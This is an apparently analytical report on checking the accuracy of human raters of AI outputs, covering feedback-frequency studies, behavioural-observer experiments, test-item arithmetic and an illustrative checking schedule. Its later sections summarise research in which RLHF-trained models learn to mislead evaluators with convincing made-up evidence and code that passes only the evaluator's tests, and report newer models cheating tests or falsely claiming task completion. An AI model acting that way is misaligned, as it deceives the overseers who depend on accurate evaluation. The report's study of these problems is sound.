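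The pre-registered *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* gives estimates from 37 studies with 1,145 participants. People who practised with less feedback scored 0.06 standard deviations higher on immediate tests and 0.21 higher on delayed ones. If the second figure is right, a typical person who practised with less feedback would do better than about 58 per cent of those who got feedback every time. The estimate is higher for delayed tests, as the guidance hypothesis predicts, but the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.47$). The two analyses drew on the same databases, so their agreement shouldn't count as two separate findings.

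These experiments had about 30 participants on average, and most were far too small to settle the matter. With 15 people in each of two groups, a study has only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.21. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take around 350 people in each group. Small studies that find a significant difference usually overestimate it, which helps explain why individual experiments have had opposite results.

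Fujii and colleagues' own experiment went against the hypothesis. Twenty people wore eye masks and learned to reach for a target in an unusual way, a bit like a hook punch. A tone grew louder the further their joint movements were from the intended pattern. Over 100 attempts, half the people heard the tone every time and half heard it every other time. Those who always heard it made smaller errors on tests without the tone, immediately afterward and the next day.

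In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024) had 60 young adults balance on a seesaw. A screen showed them how far they were from level on 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent of practice attempts. Only the 67 per cent group balanced significantly better than before, both straight after practice and a day later. The group with constant feedback got worse between those two tests. The groups changed differently over time, but no two differed significantly on any test, so the results don't establish the paper's conclusion that 67 per cent is the better frequency.

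A third experiment, *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning* (2020), also used golf putting. Its 56 participants could not see where the ball went. Some heard the result of every putt, while others heard half of the results, less often as practice went on. The results a day later again did not fit the guidance hypothesis.

People can probably learn a movement without feedback on every attempt, and constant feedback has not been shown to harm their learning. An organisation may still want to reduce feedback to save money, but this research gives it little reason to fear that frequent feedback will make its raters less accurate.

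### From movements to judgements

Even that conclusion may not carry over to rating. Someone reaching for a cup can feel their arm move, so they have their own source of information to neglect. A rater who credits Fleming alone has no comparable feeling of having made a mistake. The closest equivalent is a check that raters can do themselves, such as looking up a claim or running some code. Constant corrections might discourage such checks if raters came to treat their first answer as a guess and waited for the result. The guidance hypothesis could plausibly apply in this way, but the movement experiments did not test it.

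Rating also differs from practising a putt, where someone can use the last correction directly by hitting the next ball a little harder. A correction to one rating seldom applies so directly to the next answer. Raters are therefore less able to rely on feedback as a substitute for learning the skill, but the feedback is also harder to learn from.

Fujii's tone and the seesaw screen guided people while they were moving. Ordinary feedback reaches raters after they have given a verdict, too late to improve it. An AI assistant that highlighted suspicious sentences while the rater was reading would be more like the tone, and would give the rater more opportunity to become reliant on it than ordinary feedback does.

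Rating is closer to perceptual learning, in which people learn to notice meaningful differences in what they see or hear. In *Frequency of knowledge of results does not influence perceptual learning and retention*, Schorer, Cañal-Bruland and Cobley (2010) used videos to train novices to anticipate play in handball. They compared four feedback schedules and found no significant difference between them in learning or retention. Seven months later, participants still did better than before the training.

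This result is encouraging because the gain lasted seven months and the task involved judging a scene instead of controlling a limb. But it doesn't show that feedback produced the gain. Schorer and colleagues think the visual cues in the videos mattered more than knowing the results. If so, some of what raters learn could come from studying good examples, and they wouldn't necessarily lose it when corrections stopped. This is consistent with the physical therapists remaining more accurate a month after discussing scored videos.

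### Observers who thought nobody was checking

The evidence on lost effort comes mainly from studies of behavioural observers, who watch people and record each action using a fixed set of codes, such as "hug", "cry" and "yell". Like raters of AI outputs, they apply written definitions to varied material. In the early 1970s, several psychologists secretly measured what happened to observers' work once the observers believed checking had ended.

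*Reliability assessment of observation data* (Reid, 1970) found that every observer became markedly less accurate. On average, their agreement with the reference codings fell by 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of secret checking. The observers had a median of six hours' training and used a code with 33 categories.

Taplin and Reid (1973), in *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability*, tested whether the promise of a check would prevent the fall in accuracy. They hired 18 students to code a film of three mothers and their children at home. Two of the experimenters had prepared reference codings by coding the film separately, then replaying each passage until they agreed. The students trained until they matched at least 70 per cent of these codings on two consecutive days.

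The researchers then told the students that they would be coding new film that nobody else would code. They divided them into three groups of six:

- One group expected no further checks.
- Another expected the experimenter to check a random fifth of their sheets after all the work was finished.
- The remaining group expected checks only in certain sessions, which the experimenter would announce.

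The researchers already had reference codings for every session. Average agreement fell from 81 per cent at the end of training to 65 per cent in the first session afterwards, then ranged from 57 to 71 per cent over the next six sessions. The three groups did not differ significantly overall, so the prospect of a random check did not clearly help. In the group with announced checks, agreement rose significantly on check days and fell again afterwards.

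Reid and DeMaster (1972), in *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data*, tested observers in a preschool. They trained one pair for three weeks, until the two agreed on at least 80 per cent of entries for three days running. The researchers then told the observers they would be watching different children, which would make checking impossible. In fact, both watched the same child for part of each day. Their agreement fell from 82 per cent on the last day of training to 27 per cent the next day, and stayed between 23 and 42 per cent for nine more days.

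That drop is less extreme than it looks, because it measures agreement between two people. If their mistakes were independent and never matched, each observer's accuracy would have fallen from about 91 per cent to 52 per cent. That is still a large decline, but it comes from a single pair of observers.

Reid and DeMaster also followed two pairs who expected announced checks. Average agreement fell by four points on the first day after training and by another ten on the second. It ranged from 57 to 66 per cent on days without an announced check, but rose to 76 and 72 per cent on the two days with one. These pairs seem to have slipped less than the pair who expected no checks, though they had trained to a lower standard.

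### Inability or lack of effort

A fall in scores after training doesn't prove that the students stopped trying, because Taplin and Reid changed several things at once when training ended. During training, the experimenter coached each student through the coding of two people in a film clip, then left the student to code three others in the same clip alone, and only those three counted towards the score. After training, the coaching and the known checks both stopped, so students lost a useful warm-up as well as a reason to be careful.

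The film may also have become harder. Every student saw the clips in the order the researchers filmed them, so the later sessions used different material from the training sessions. Agreement tended to be lower on more complex clips, with a correlation of −0.52 between complexity and agreement. Training ended only when a student had two good days in a row, so some of the final training scores were probably raised by luck.

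The announced checks are better evidence that the observers had been making less effort. On those days they got no coaching or correction. They knew only that someone would compare their work with a standard, and they wrote "to be checked" on each sheet. Taplin and Reid's other two groups showed no significant rise in the same sessions, so easier film can't explain the improvement. The observers must have been able to recover at least some of the lost accuracy whenever they chose.

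A chance event in Reid and DeMaster's study supports this. On the seventh day of secret checking, the four observers attended a psychology lecture that described Reid's earlier experiment. DeMaster, who was the teaching assistant, reported that they looked surprised. Their agreement that day was close to the training standard, and the next day it fell again. They could hardly have learned the code in an hour, but the lecture could have made them suspect that somebody was watching.

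Reliability also dropped among experienced observers when they did not know they were being checked. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) had two assessors check the same observers, sometimes openly and sometimes in secret. Taplin and Reid, who cite an earlier presentation of this work, report that the observers had at least three months' training and experience and used a code with only nine categories. Even so, the drop was larger than Reid's 25 points. If lack of skill had been the main problem, these observers' reliability should have dropped less than that of Reid's beginners.

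Romanczyk and colleagues also found that open checking changed what observers recorded, not just how carefully they worked. Each assessor used a slightly different version of the code, and observers who knew which assessor would check them agreed more with that assessor than with the other. A rater of AI outputs might likewise become stricter about style when the reviewer checking them is strict about style. The rater would then score well on the checks but return to a different standard afterward, even if they were never careless.

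While they were being checked secretly, the observers recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor did. Inattentive people seem more likely to overlook something than to invent it. If the same is true of raters, those who put in less effort would mostly catch a smaller share of faults, and an organisation that watched only for false alarms would not notice.

None of these studies measured the observers before training, so we don't know how much of their improvement they kept. But a student who had never learned Taplin and Reid's code could hardly have matched the reference at all. If agreement before training was close to zero, observers who fell from 81 to 65 per cent kept about 80 per cent of their improvement. The fall is serious for anyone who needs accurate data, but training clearly had a lasting effect. Taplin and Reid suggest training observers well beyond the required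 standard so that they still meet it after the drop.

In audit and feedback, someone reviews doctors' everyday decisions and tells the doctors how they compare with a standard. Gerber and colleagues (2014) found that antibiotic prescribing returned towards its old level after a programme of this kind ended. The doctors probably had not forgotten the guidelines, but the reports may have served as reminders as well as checks. Without them, a busy doctor could slip back into an old habit without deciding to make less effort.

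### A quick test with an announced check

An organisation can use the observers' behaviour to work out why its own raters have become less accurate. Suppose raters score 80 per cent on test items while they get feedback, and 70 per cent on hidden items a month after it stops. The organisation then announces a test, still without feedback, and they score 78 per cent. The raters regained eight of the ten lost points once they knew they were being checked, so most of the fall seems to come from reduced effort. If they had scored 71 per cent, they would more likely have needed help to judge well.

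The announced items must be new to the raters and as difficult as the hidden ones. Even then, an announced test is only an easy first check, because it can overstate the role of effort. People may take more care over a special test than they did during training. Reid and DeMaster's observers, for example, agreed more on announced checks than the training standard had required.

### A two-by-two experiment

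A better way to separate the causes is to vary feedback and checking independently. An experiment could run as follows:

1. All raters judge a first set of items without feedback, to establish their starting accuracy.
2. All of them then work with feedback, knowing that the organisation checks their work.
3. The researchers randomly assign them to four groups. Two groups keep getting feedback and two don't. Within each pair, one group hears that checks on its ordinary work will continue and the other hears that they have ended.
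4. Hidden test items measure every group's accuracy in the same way, immediately and again some weeks later.

If accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent when both feedback and checks end, the four groups could show any of these patterns:

| Cause of the fall | Feedback, checks expected | Feedback, no checks expected | No feedback, checks expected | No feedback, no checks expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
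| Reliance on feedback | 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Lost effort | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Both equally | 80% | 75% | 75% | 70% |

The outer two columns are the same whatever caused accuracy to fall. An organisation that ends feedback and checks together, as happened in most of the observer studies, sees only those columns, so it can't identify the cause.

The group that gets feedback but expects no checks is the hardest to arrange, because a correction shows the rater that someone has compared their answer with a reference. The researchers could avoid this problem by giving feedback only on clearly labelled practice items in a separate session, then telling raters that nobody will check their ordinary work.

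But the hidden test items would make that statement false. The early observer studies accepted such deception, and Taplin and Reid gave their students a cover story even after the work was over. Deceiving people who rate for a living is harder to justify, and it may not work for long if they talk to one another. An honest alternative is to promise that results during the experiment will not affect anyone's pay or future work, and to keep that promise. This tests whether such consequences sustain effort, which is probably what an organisation most wants to know, although some raters may still try hard because someone is watching.

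The experiment would need far more people than the observer studies had. If each rater judged 50 hidden items, and raters' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of eight points, it would take about 120 raters across the four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point effect of feedback or of expected checks. Feedback might help only raters who expect checks. Detecting a five-point difference in its effect between raters who expect checks and those who don't would take about 480.

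The researchers should also spread each trainer's raters evenly across the groups, as Taplin and Reid did. Students trained by the professor were less reliable throughout the study than those trained by the graduate students. The professor had done the earlier research on falling accuracy, and Taplin and Reid wonder if he somehow conveyed that he expected it. If he had trained only one group's raters, their lower reliability would have looked like an effect of the checks.

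Taplin and Reid's study contains half of this design. None of their students got feedback after training, and some expected random checks while others expected none. The two groups did not differ significantly, but this is only limited evidence against lost effort as an explanation. With six students in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The threat of checking was also weak, since the checks would happen only after the work was finished and the researchers mentioned no penalty for a poor result.

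*The effects of feedback on observer reliability* instead varied the feedback that pairs of observers received. Pairs told how well they agreed with each other and with the reference kept improving, while pairs given no feedback became less reliable. Pairs told only how well they agreed with each other came to agree more with each other but less with the reference. If an organisation replaced test items with reports on how often raters agree, its raters could likewise drift from the correct answers while its agreement figures improved.

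Observers may have improved with full feedback because they needed the information or because they needed the incentive. A pair that regularly hears how well it matches the reference also knows that somebody is checking, while a pair that hears nothing may assume that nobody is. The full two-by-two design would separate these explanations. Both studies used behavioural observers, so the relative importance of reliance on feedback and lost effort could also differ for people who judge AI outputs all day, under time pressure and for pay.

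## How often to check, and when to check less

The behavioural observers became less accurate when they thought nobody was checking, so it is risky to stop checking altogether. An organisation may still be able to check less, and how much less depends first on how many test items it takes to measure a rater's accuracy.

### What a given number of test items can show

If a rater's true accuracy is $p$, a score based on $n$ test items has a standard error of

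$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a rater whose true accuracy is 80 per cent, the standard error of measured accuracy is 8 percentage points with 25 check items, 4 points with 100 and 2 points with 400. A rater who gets 20 out of 25 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from about 61 to 91 per cent.

Noticing a decline takes more items than people tend to expect. Suppose a rater is normally right 90 per cent of the time. The organisation wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall to 80 per cent, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. It needs

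$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

test items. If the rater makes 200 judgements a day and 5 per cent are test items, collecting 69 takes seven days. A fall to 85 per cent would take about 253 items, or five working weeks. Both figures treat the normal accuracy of 90 per cent as known. If it is only an estimate from an equally long earlier period, detecting the fall to 80 per cent takes about 157 items in each period.

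A fixed percentage of test items suits some jobs much better than others, because the number of test items is what matters. The Gemini rater who had 15 minutes per task could finish about 32 tasks in an eight-hour day. If 5 per cent of them were test items, she would take 43 working days to collect 69. Collecting them in seven days would require nearly a third of her tasks to be tests.

Missed faults are harder still to measure, because only the faulty test items provide information about them. If 10 of 100 test items are faulty and the rater catches about 70 per cent of faults, the estimated hit rate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Making half the items faulty reduces this to about 6.

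### The square-root rule

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out how many test items give the most accurate final estimates when each worker can answer only a fixed number of items. They did not aim to assess individual workers.

The simplest version assumes that workers estimate a number, such as a price. Each answer is the true value plus the worker's constant bias plus random noise, which is equally large for everyone. The organisation averages a worker's errors on $k$ test items to estimate the bias, subtracts it from the worker's other answers, and then averages across workers. If each worker answers $\ell$ items in total, the mean squared error of the result is proportional to

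$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{\ell - k}.$$

More test items improve the estimate of the bias, which lowers the top of the fraction, but they leave fewer answers to the ordinary items, which lowers the bottom. The best $k$ is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$, or about ten test items in 100. Using only one test item in 100, or as many as 50, would raise the mean squared error by about two-thirds. The best $k$ rises to roughly $\sqrt{2\ell}$ if workers have no bias but differ in how noisy they are, and to $\sqrt{3\ell}$ if they differ in both bias and noise.

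The rule did fairly well on real data. It closely matched the best number of test items for 386 people's forecasts of American football results. For 155 students' estimates of the prices of household goods, it suggested too few test items, but this did little harm. The students all tended to underestimate prices, so comparing them only with one another would have hidden the error.

A more elaborate method estimates every worker's bias from all the answers, including those to ordinary items. It needs far fewer test items when its assumptions hold. But in a simulation where workers had biases that the method ignored, it needed almost half the items to be test items and was still less accurate than the simple method.

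The square-root rule is reasonable for a short crowdsourcing job but poor for monitoring someone over months. A rater who makes 200 judgements a day for 60 days makes 12,000 in total, for which the rule gives about 110 test items, or fewer than two a day. At that rate, it would take more than seven weeks to collect the 69 items needed to notice a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. The rule makes no allowance for drift because it assumes that a worker's bias never changes.

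### Checking more when in doubt

Many organisations simply pick a percentage. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) says that requesters typically use a fixed 10 to 30 per cent of questions as tests. Three projects collecting the same kind of language data used 13, 20 and 30 per cent, and dismissed workers who scored below 67, 80 and 85 per cent respectively. It is hard to learn from these choices, partly because most crowdsourcing papers leave out details such as their criteria for rejecting work, according to earlier reviews cited in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021).

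Bragg and colleagues wrote a program that adjusts the testing to each worker. It assumes a worker is either skilled or unskilled, and either diligent or guessing. After every test answer, it updates the probability of each state, then chooses whether to test the worker again, give them ordinary work, or replace them.

A small example shows why this leads to more tests after a mistake. Suppose skilful workers are right 90 per cent of the time, unskilful ones 60 per cent, and the two are equally common. After four right answers, the probability that a new worker is skilful rises from 50 to 84 per cent. If the fifth answer is wrong, it drops to 56 per cent. That one error cancels more than three right answers and leaves the organisation almost as uncertain as at the start, so another test is more useful at that point than at any time since the worker began.

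Uncertainty about whether a worker is still answering carefully also grows between tests. If a diligent worker has a 1 per cent chance of lapsing into guessing after each question, the chance of a lapse is 6 per cent after six questions and 18 per cent after 20. In simulations with this lapse rate, the program tested workers at the start, then made about one in every six questions a test, and tested more often after an error. If workers never lapse, the best policy is to do all the testing at the beginning.

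The researchers also replayed stored answers from Mechanical Turk workers who had matched phrases to Wikipedia entries. On one set, the program collected 2,656 answers with 90.8 per cent accuracy, while a fixed test of seven questions at the start produced 2,895 answers with 87.5 per cent accuracy. Bragg and colleagues report this as 111 per cent more "reward", but their scoring subtracted nearly six times as much for a wrong answer as it added for a right one, so a modest gain in accuracy more than doubled the score. The program helped less on another set, where poor workers tended to leave on their own.

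These replays didn't test whether the program could detect when a good worker's accuracy had started to fall. The data had no timestamps, so the researchers shuffled each worker's answers, which would have removed any decline over time. Only the simulations included lapses. The model also assumes that workers never improve, and its only response to a poor worker is to replace them. Bragg (2018) extended the model in *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing* to choose between teaching, testing and ordinary work, but tested the extension on simulated workers.

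*CrowdEval* (Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues, 2018) uses fewer reference answers by judging workers partly on their agreement with one another. It changes the mix of the two kinds of check according to how reliable the workers seem. The paper reports higher accuracy and lower cost on Mechanical Turk data. This approach is risky for AI outputs, because raters who share an error will receive fewer of the reference checks that could expose it.

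### Intervals in laboratories, clinics and factories

Laboratories have to decide how often to recalibrate scales, thermometers and other instruments. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), published jointly by the international bodies for laboratory accreditation (ILAC) and legal metrology (OIML), describes several methods. One is the "staircase", in which the interval before the next calibration grows after a good result and shrinks after a bad one. An organisation could similarly assess a steady rater every two weeks instead of every week, and return to weekly assessments after a poor result. Unlike an instrument, a rater may work harder when an assessment is due, so the test items need to stay hidden even as they become rarer.

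OIML's *Revision of D 10* (2022) describes a new note in the current guidance that lists calibration intervals, process control and intermediate checks (those made between calibrations) as separate ways to keep measurements tied to a reference. The equivalent for raters would be to schedule retraining sessions separately from hidden test items, so that having fewer sessions doesn't mean fewer tests.

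Some clinical projects schedule checks by the number of cases rated instead of by days. In *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues (2025) had raters at two American clinics for early psychosis repeat an agreement exercise after every 20 new patients. The two sites also met once a year to reduce drift. Counting cases makes sense if raters drift because of what they read, since busy raters would then drift sooner. The study did not compare the 20-patient interval with any other.

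The strictest model comes from factories that use continuous sampling plans, which the engineer Harold Dodge introduced in a 1943 publication. Inspectors check every unit until a set number in a row are good. They then check only a random fraction, but go back to checking everything as soon as they find a defect. This works well when defects are rare. For example, if inspectors need 20 good units in a row before they can switch to checking one in ten, and 1 per cent of units are defective, they will check about 12 per cent of units in the long run.

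Raters make too many ordinary mistakes for this rule to suit them. For a steady rater who is wrong 10 per cent of the time, it would mean checking about 48 per cent of their work, because even a good rater seldom gets 20 items in a row right. A rule for raters should reduce checking after a good record over many items, and increase it only after more errors than is normal for that rater.

A little arithmetic helps to decide how far to relax. Suppose a rater starts to drift once every $T$ working days on average, the drift does $D$ dollars of damage a day until somebody notices, and noticing takes $N$ test items. If the organisation uses $f$ test items a day at $c$ dollars each, the average daily cost and the cheapest rate are

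$$cf + \frac{DN}{Tf} \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = \sqrt{\frac{DN}{cT}}.$$

For a rater who makes 200 judgements a day, a drop from 90 to 80 per cent accuracy means 20 more errors a day. If each error costs 10 dollars, each test item costs 2.80 dollars and detecting the drop takes 69 test items, the cheapest rate is about ten tests a day for a rater who drifts every 50 days and about five for one who drifts every 200. A rater who is four times as stable therefore still needs half as many tests. Nobody knows how often a new rater will drift, which is a good reason to start with frequent checks.

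### Telling raters less often than measuring them

The organisation can choose how often to measure a rater's accuracy separately from how often to tell the rater the result. For example, it can score ten hidden items every day and report on all of them, a few, or none. If it cuts the reports but keeps scoring, it will see whether accuracy falls, but if it cuts both at once, it loses the data it needs to check.

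*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reduced tests and feedback together. In its fading schedule, tests grew rarer at intervals based on the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13). Workers saw the correct answer after every test, so the experiment can't show whether they needed the answers or only the tests to stay accurate.

Running fewer tests saves raters' time and the cost of reference answers. The main benefit of issuing fewer reports is that the test items stay usable for longer.

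Suppose a rater judges 50 hidden items in a week and gets five wrong, one of them badly. The main ways of reducing feedback would have these effects:

| Method | What the rater hears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fading, now at one result in five | Ten results, probably including one error | Takes no account of how well the rater is doing |
| Large errors only | One correction | Leaves a small, steady bias alone |
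| Delayed summary | Five errors in 50, with the kinds of item missed | Arrives after the rater has forgotten the reasoning |
| Feedback on request | Results for the items the rater asks about | Misses mistakes that the rater feels sure of |

Reporting only large errors works better for scores than for choices between two answers, because the size of an error in a score can be measured. For choices, the organisation would have to define a large error by its consequences, such as approving a dangerous instruction. Even with scores, a rater who scores every answer one point too high on a seven-point scale would never hear about it if only errors of two points or more were reported.

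Summaries are the best way to show a pattern, including whether a rater's confidence is justified, but they need enough items. If a rater is 90 per cent accurate on 50 items, the weekly score has a standard error of about 4 points. A rater who hears that they fell from 92 to 88 per cent may change a method that was working well.

Feedback on request focuses effort on the items raters find hard, but it can miss fluent false answers, which often don't feel hard. A rater who confidently credits Fleming alone has no reason to ask for feedback.

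The best approach is probably to give raters a regular summary of their results and to correct them promptly after any serious error. The main reasons to give less feedback are cost and keeping test items secret, not any proven harm to learning. But raters who don't see their results can't dispute a wrong reference answer. An organisation can limit this problem by revealing the answers when it retires the items and accepting appeals then.

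### An illustrative schedule for 20 raters

No trial supports a particular schedule for checking raters of AI outputs, so the one below only illustrates how the parts of a schedule fit together. It assumes 20 raters have passed a qualifying test, are normally right 90 per cent of the time, and each make 200 short judgements a day for 12 working weeks.

The organisation keeps teaching items, which come with an answer and an explanation, separate from hidden test items, which do not. Raters know that hidden tests will continue throughout.

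| Weeks | Hidden items per day | Teaching items per day | Share of work | Other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | 10 | 10% | None |
| 3–4 | 10 | 2 | 6% | Weekly summary of hidden results |
| 5–8 | 10 | 0 | 5% | None, except after an alarm |
| 9–12 | 5 | 0 | 2.5% | Summary of weeks 5–8 |

Feedback stops in week 5, but the rate of hidden testing stays the same until week 9. Weeks 5 to 8 therefore test how well raters retain what they learned, using 4,000 hidden judgements across the team. If the team's average falls more than about two points below its level in weeks 3 and 4, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

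The alarm rule uses simple counts. A cumulative sum chart would usually react a little sooner, but a count is easier to explain to the raters:

1. The organisation counts each rater's errors in every block of 50 hidden items, which takes one week at first and two weeks from week 9.
2. If a rater makes ten or more errors in a block, the organisation raises the rate to 20 hidden items a day for a week.
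3. If the rater makes fewer than 15 errors in those 100 items, the normal schedule resumes. Otherwise the rater takes a short announced test, to see whether effort is the problem, and has a half-day of retraining on the kinds of item they missed.
4. Another week at 20 items a day shows whether the retraining worked. If it did not, the rater moves to different work.
5. When the model or the guidelines change, everyone returns to at least ten hidden items a day, including new ones.

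If a rater's error rate doubles to 20 per cent, the chance of an alarm is 56 per cent after one block and 80 per cent after two. The extra week confirms about 92 per cent of real declines of this size. If nobody's accuracy changes, the team's 200 blocks will produce about five false alarms. The extra week will rule out most of these, since a rater whose accuracy hasn't changed has only a 7 per cent chance of making 15 or more errors in 100.

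For the cost, suppose that raters earn 24 dollars an hour and experts 60, that a judgement takes two minutes and an explanation one minute to read, and that each reference answer takes an expert 20 minutes. The hidden pool has 1,000 items, so each one serves ten raters on average, and the teaching pool has 120. The budget allows for eight alarms and three retrainings:

| Expense | Dollars |
|---|---|
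| Raters' time on 12,400 hidden and teaching items | 9,920 |
| Raters' time reading explanations | 960 |
| 1,120 reference answers | 22,400 |
| Up to 825 extra test items after alarms and retraining | 660 |
| Three retraining sessions | 648 |
| Total | 34,588 |

This cost equals 18 per cent of the raters' pay of 192,000 dollars, although only about 5 per cent of their judgements are on hidden or teaching items. Nearly two-thirds of it is for reference answers. Halving the number of hidden tests while keeping the same pool of items would save only 4,000 dollars, so reusing items in the next quarter could save more, as long as the raters haven't started to recognise them. Using a fixed 20 per cent of judgements as tests would cost 38,400 dollars in raters' time alone.

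The schedule would not suit raters who finish only 32 long answers a day, because ten hidden items would take up almost a third of their work. With two a day, the organisation would have 200 results a week across the team, enough to measure the team's average accuracy to within about 4 points. It would have only about 40 results a month for each rater, so it could catch a collapse in one person's accuracy fairly quickly but might take months to notice a slow decline.

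## Whether accuracy on checkable outputs extends to outputs nobody can check

A test item needs a reference answer, so the pool can contain only questions that somebody has settled. This excludes many of the judgments that developers most want raters to get right, such as whether a long research plan is sound. When experts disagree about an item, or would need a week to check it, the organisation usually leaves it out. The advice to choose test items whose answers are certain has the same effect. Test items therefore tend to be easier and clearer than the items raters judge in their ordinary work.

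Suppose a rater judges 1,000 outputs, of which a fifth are hard, and the test items resemble only the others:

| Outputs | Number | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, like the test items | 800 | 95% | 40 |
| Hard, never sampled | 200 | 70% | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |

The test score of 95 per cent suggests 50 errors, half the real number. Adding test items would only make the organisation more certain of a figure that is 5 points too high. With 400 items, the standard error would be about 1 point. The organisation could also miss a serious decline. If each task is a choice between two answers and the rater starts guessing on the hard ones, total errors will rise from 100 to 140 while the test score stays at 95 per cent.

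### How training selects the errors that raters miss

Training also changes which errors a model makes. Say a model gives 100 wrong answers in every 1,000. Seventy contain obvious errors, which raters catch 90 per cent of the time, and 30 contain subtle errors, which they catch 30 per cent of the time. If each round of training eliminates errors in proportion to how often raters catch them, the model changes as follows:

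| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Share of errors that raters catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 72% |
| After one round | 7 | 21 | 45% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 15 | 33% |

The raters haven't changed. On test items based on the original model's errors, they would still catch 72 per cent.

The outcome in this example is good overall, because the model makes far fewer errors. It would be much worse if the model learned to make wrong answers look better instead of learning the right ones. If subtle errors replaced all 72 errors that raters caught, the model would still be wrong 100 times, but raters would approve 66 wrong answers instead of 28.

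*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a problem of this kind in small models with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The reward was designed to imitate human judgements, taken either from the same kind of task or from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

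The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which:

| Task and reward | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements from the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
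| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. In the worst case, readers did worse than chance. The figures for accepted outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their made-up evidence was more convincing. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

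When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The models are small and now old, and the reward for programs only simulated human ratings. The experiment also didn't compare raters who got feedback on the new errors with raters who got none, so we can't tell from it how many of those errors people could have learned to catch.

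### The argument about automated research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a May 2026 paper from UK AISI, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that carry out safety research. Some judgements in this research have no clear criteria, such as how far an honesty test on a weak model applies to a stronger one. The paper's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers judge the agents' research, and training rewards the agents for approval.
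2. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.
3. Later reviewers have many of the same blind spots, so further review misses these errors too.
4. In most fields, later experiments expose mistakes. In safety research, the mistake may come to light only after a harmful model is in use.

The paper adds that agents may make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes and produce research faster than people can review it carefully.

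The results from Wen and colleagues support the claim about training, at least for small models and short tasks. The rest is mostly untested. The paper cites bad behaviour in newer models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. But the paper also says that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

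A falling catch rate doesn't by itself mean that more errors get through. In the example with obvious and subtle errors, raters caught a smaller share after each round, but the model also made fewer errors. Human researchers also write for reviewers, so the comparison with human work depends on approval shaping agents' research more strongly than it shapes theirs. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it.

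In a direct test, the same raters would judge outputs from several successive versions of a model, and experts would examine a random sample of those outputs at length. If the argument is right, raters should keep catching planted errors of the old kinds but catch a shrinking share of the new kinds the model makes.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

An AI assistant could help raters find errors they would otherwise miss. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was the reference answer. Online raters not selected for fact-checking skill were right 75.1 per cent of the time when working alone. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time.

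The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its usable verdicts to measure its confidence. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62 per cent or less, the AI was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3 per cent accuracy overall, better than either alone.

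The raters' majority verdict was also at least nine points less accurate on these sentences than on the whole set. Another weakness of dividing the work by confidence is that people never see the AI's confident errors. Judging by the published percentages, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that it kept. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the reported result may be slightly too favourable.

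Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the AI's work. On the 280 uncertain sentences, unassisted raters were right 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for those who saw the search results and selected quotations but no verdict. No other kind of help significantly improved overall accuracy.

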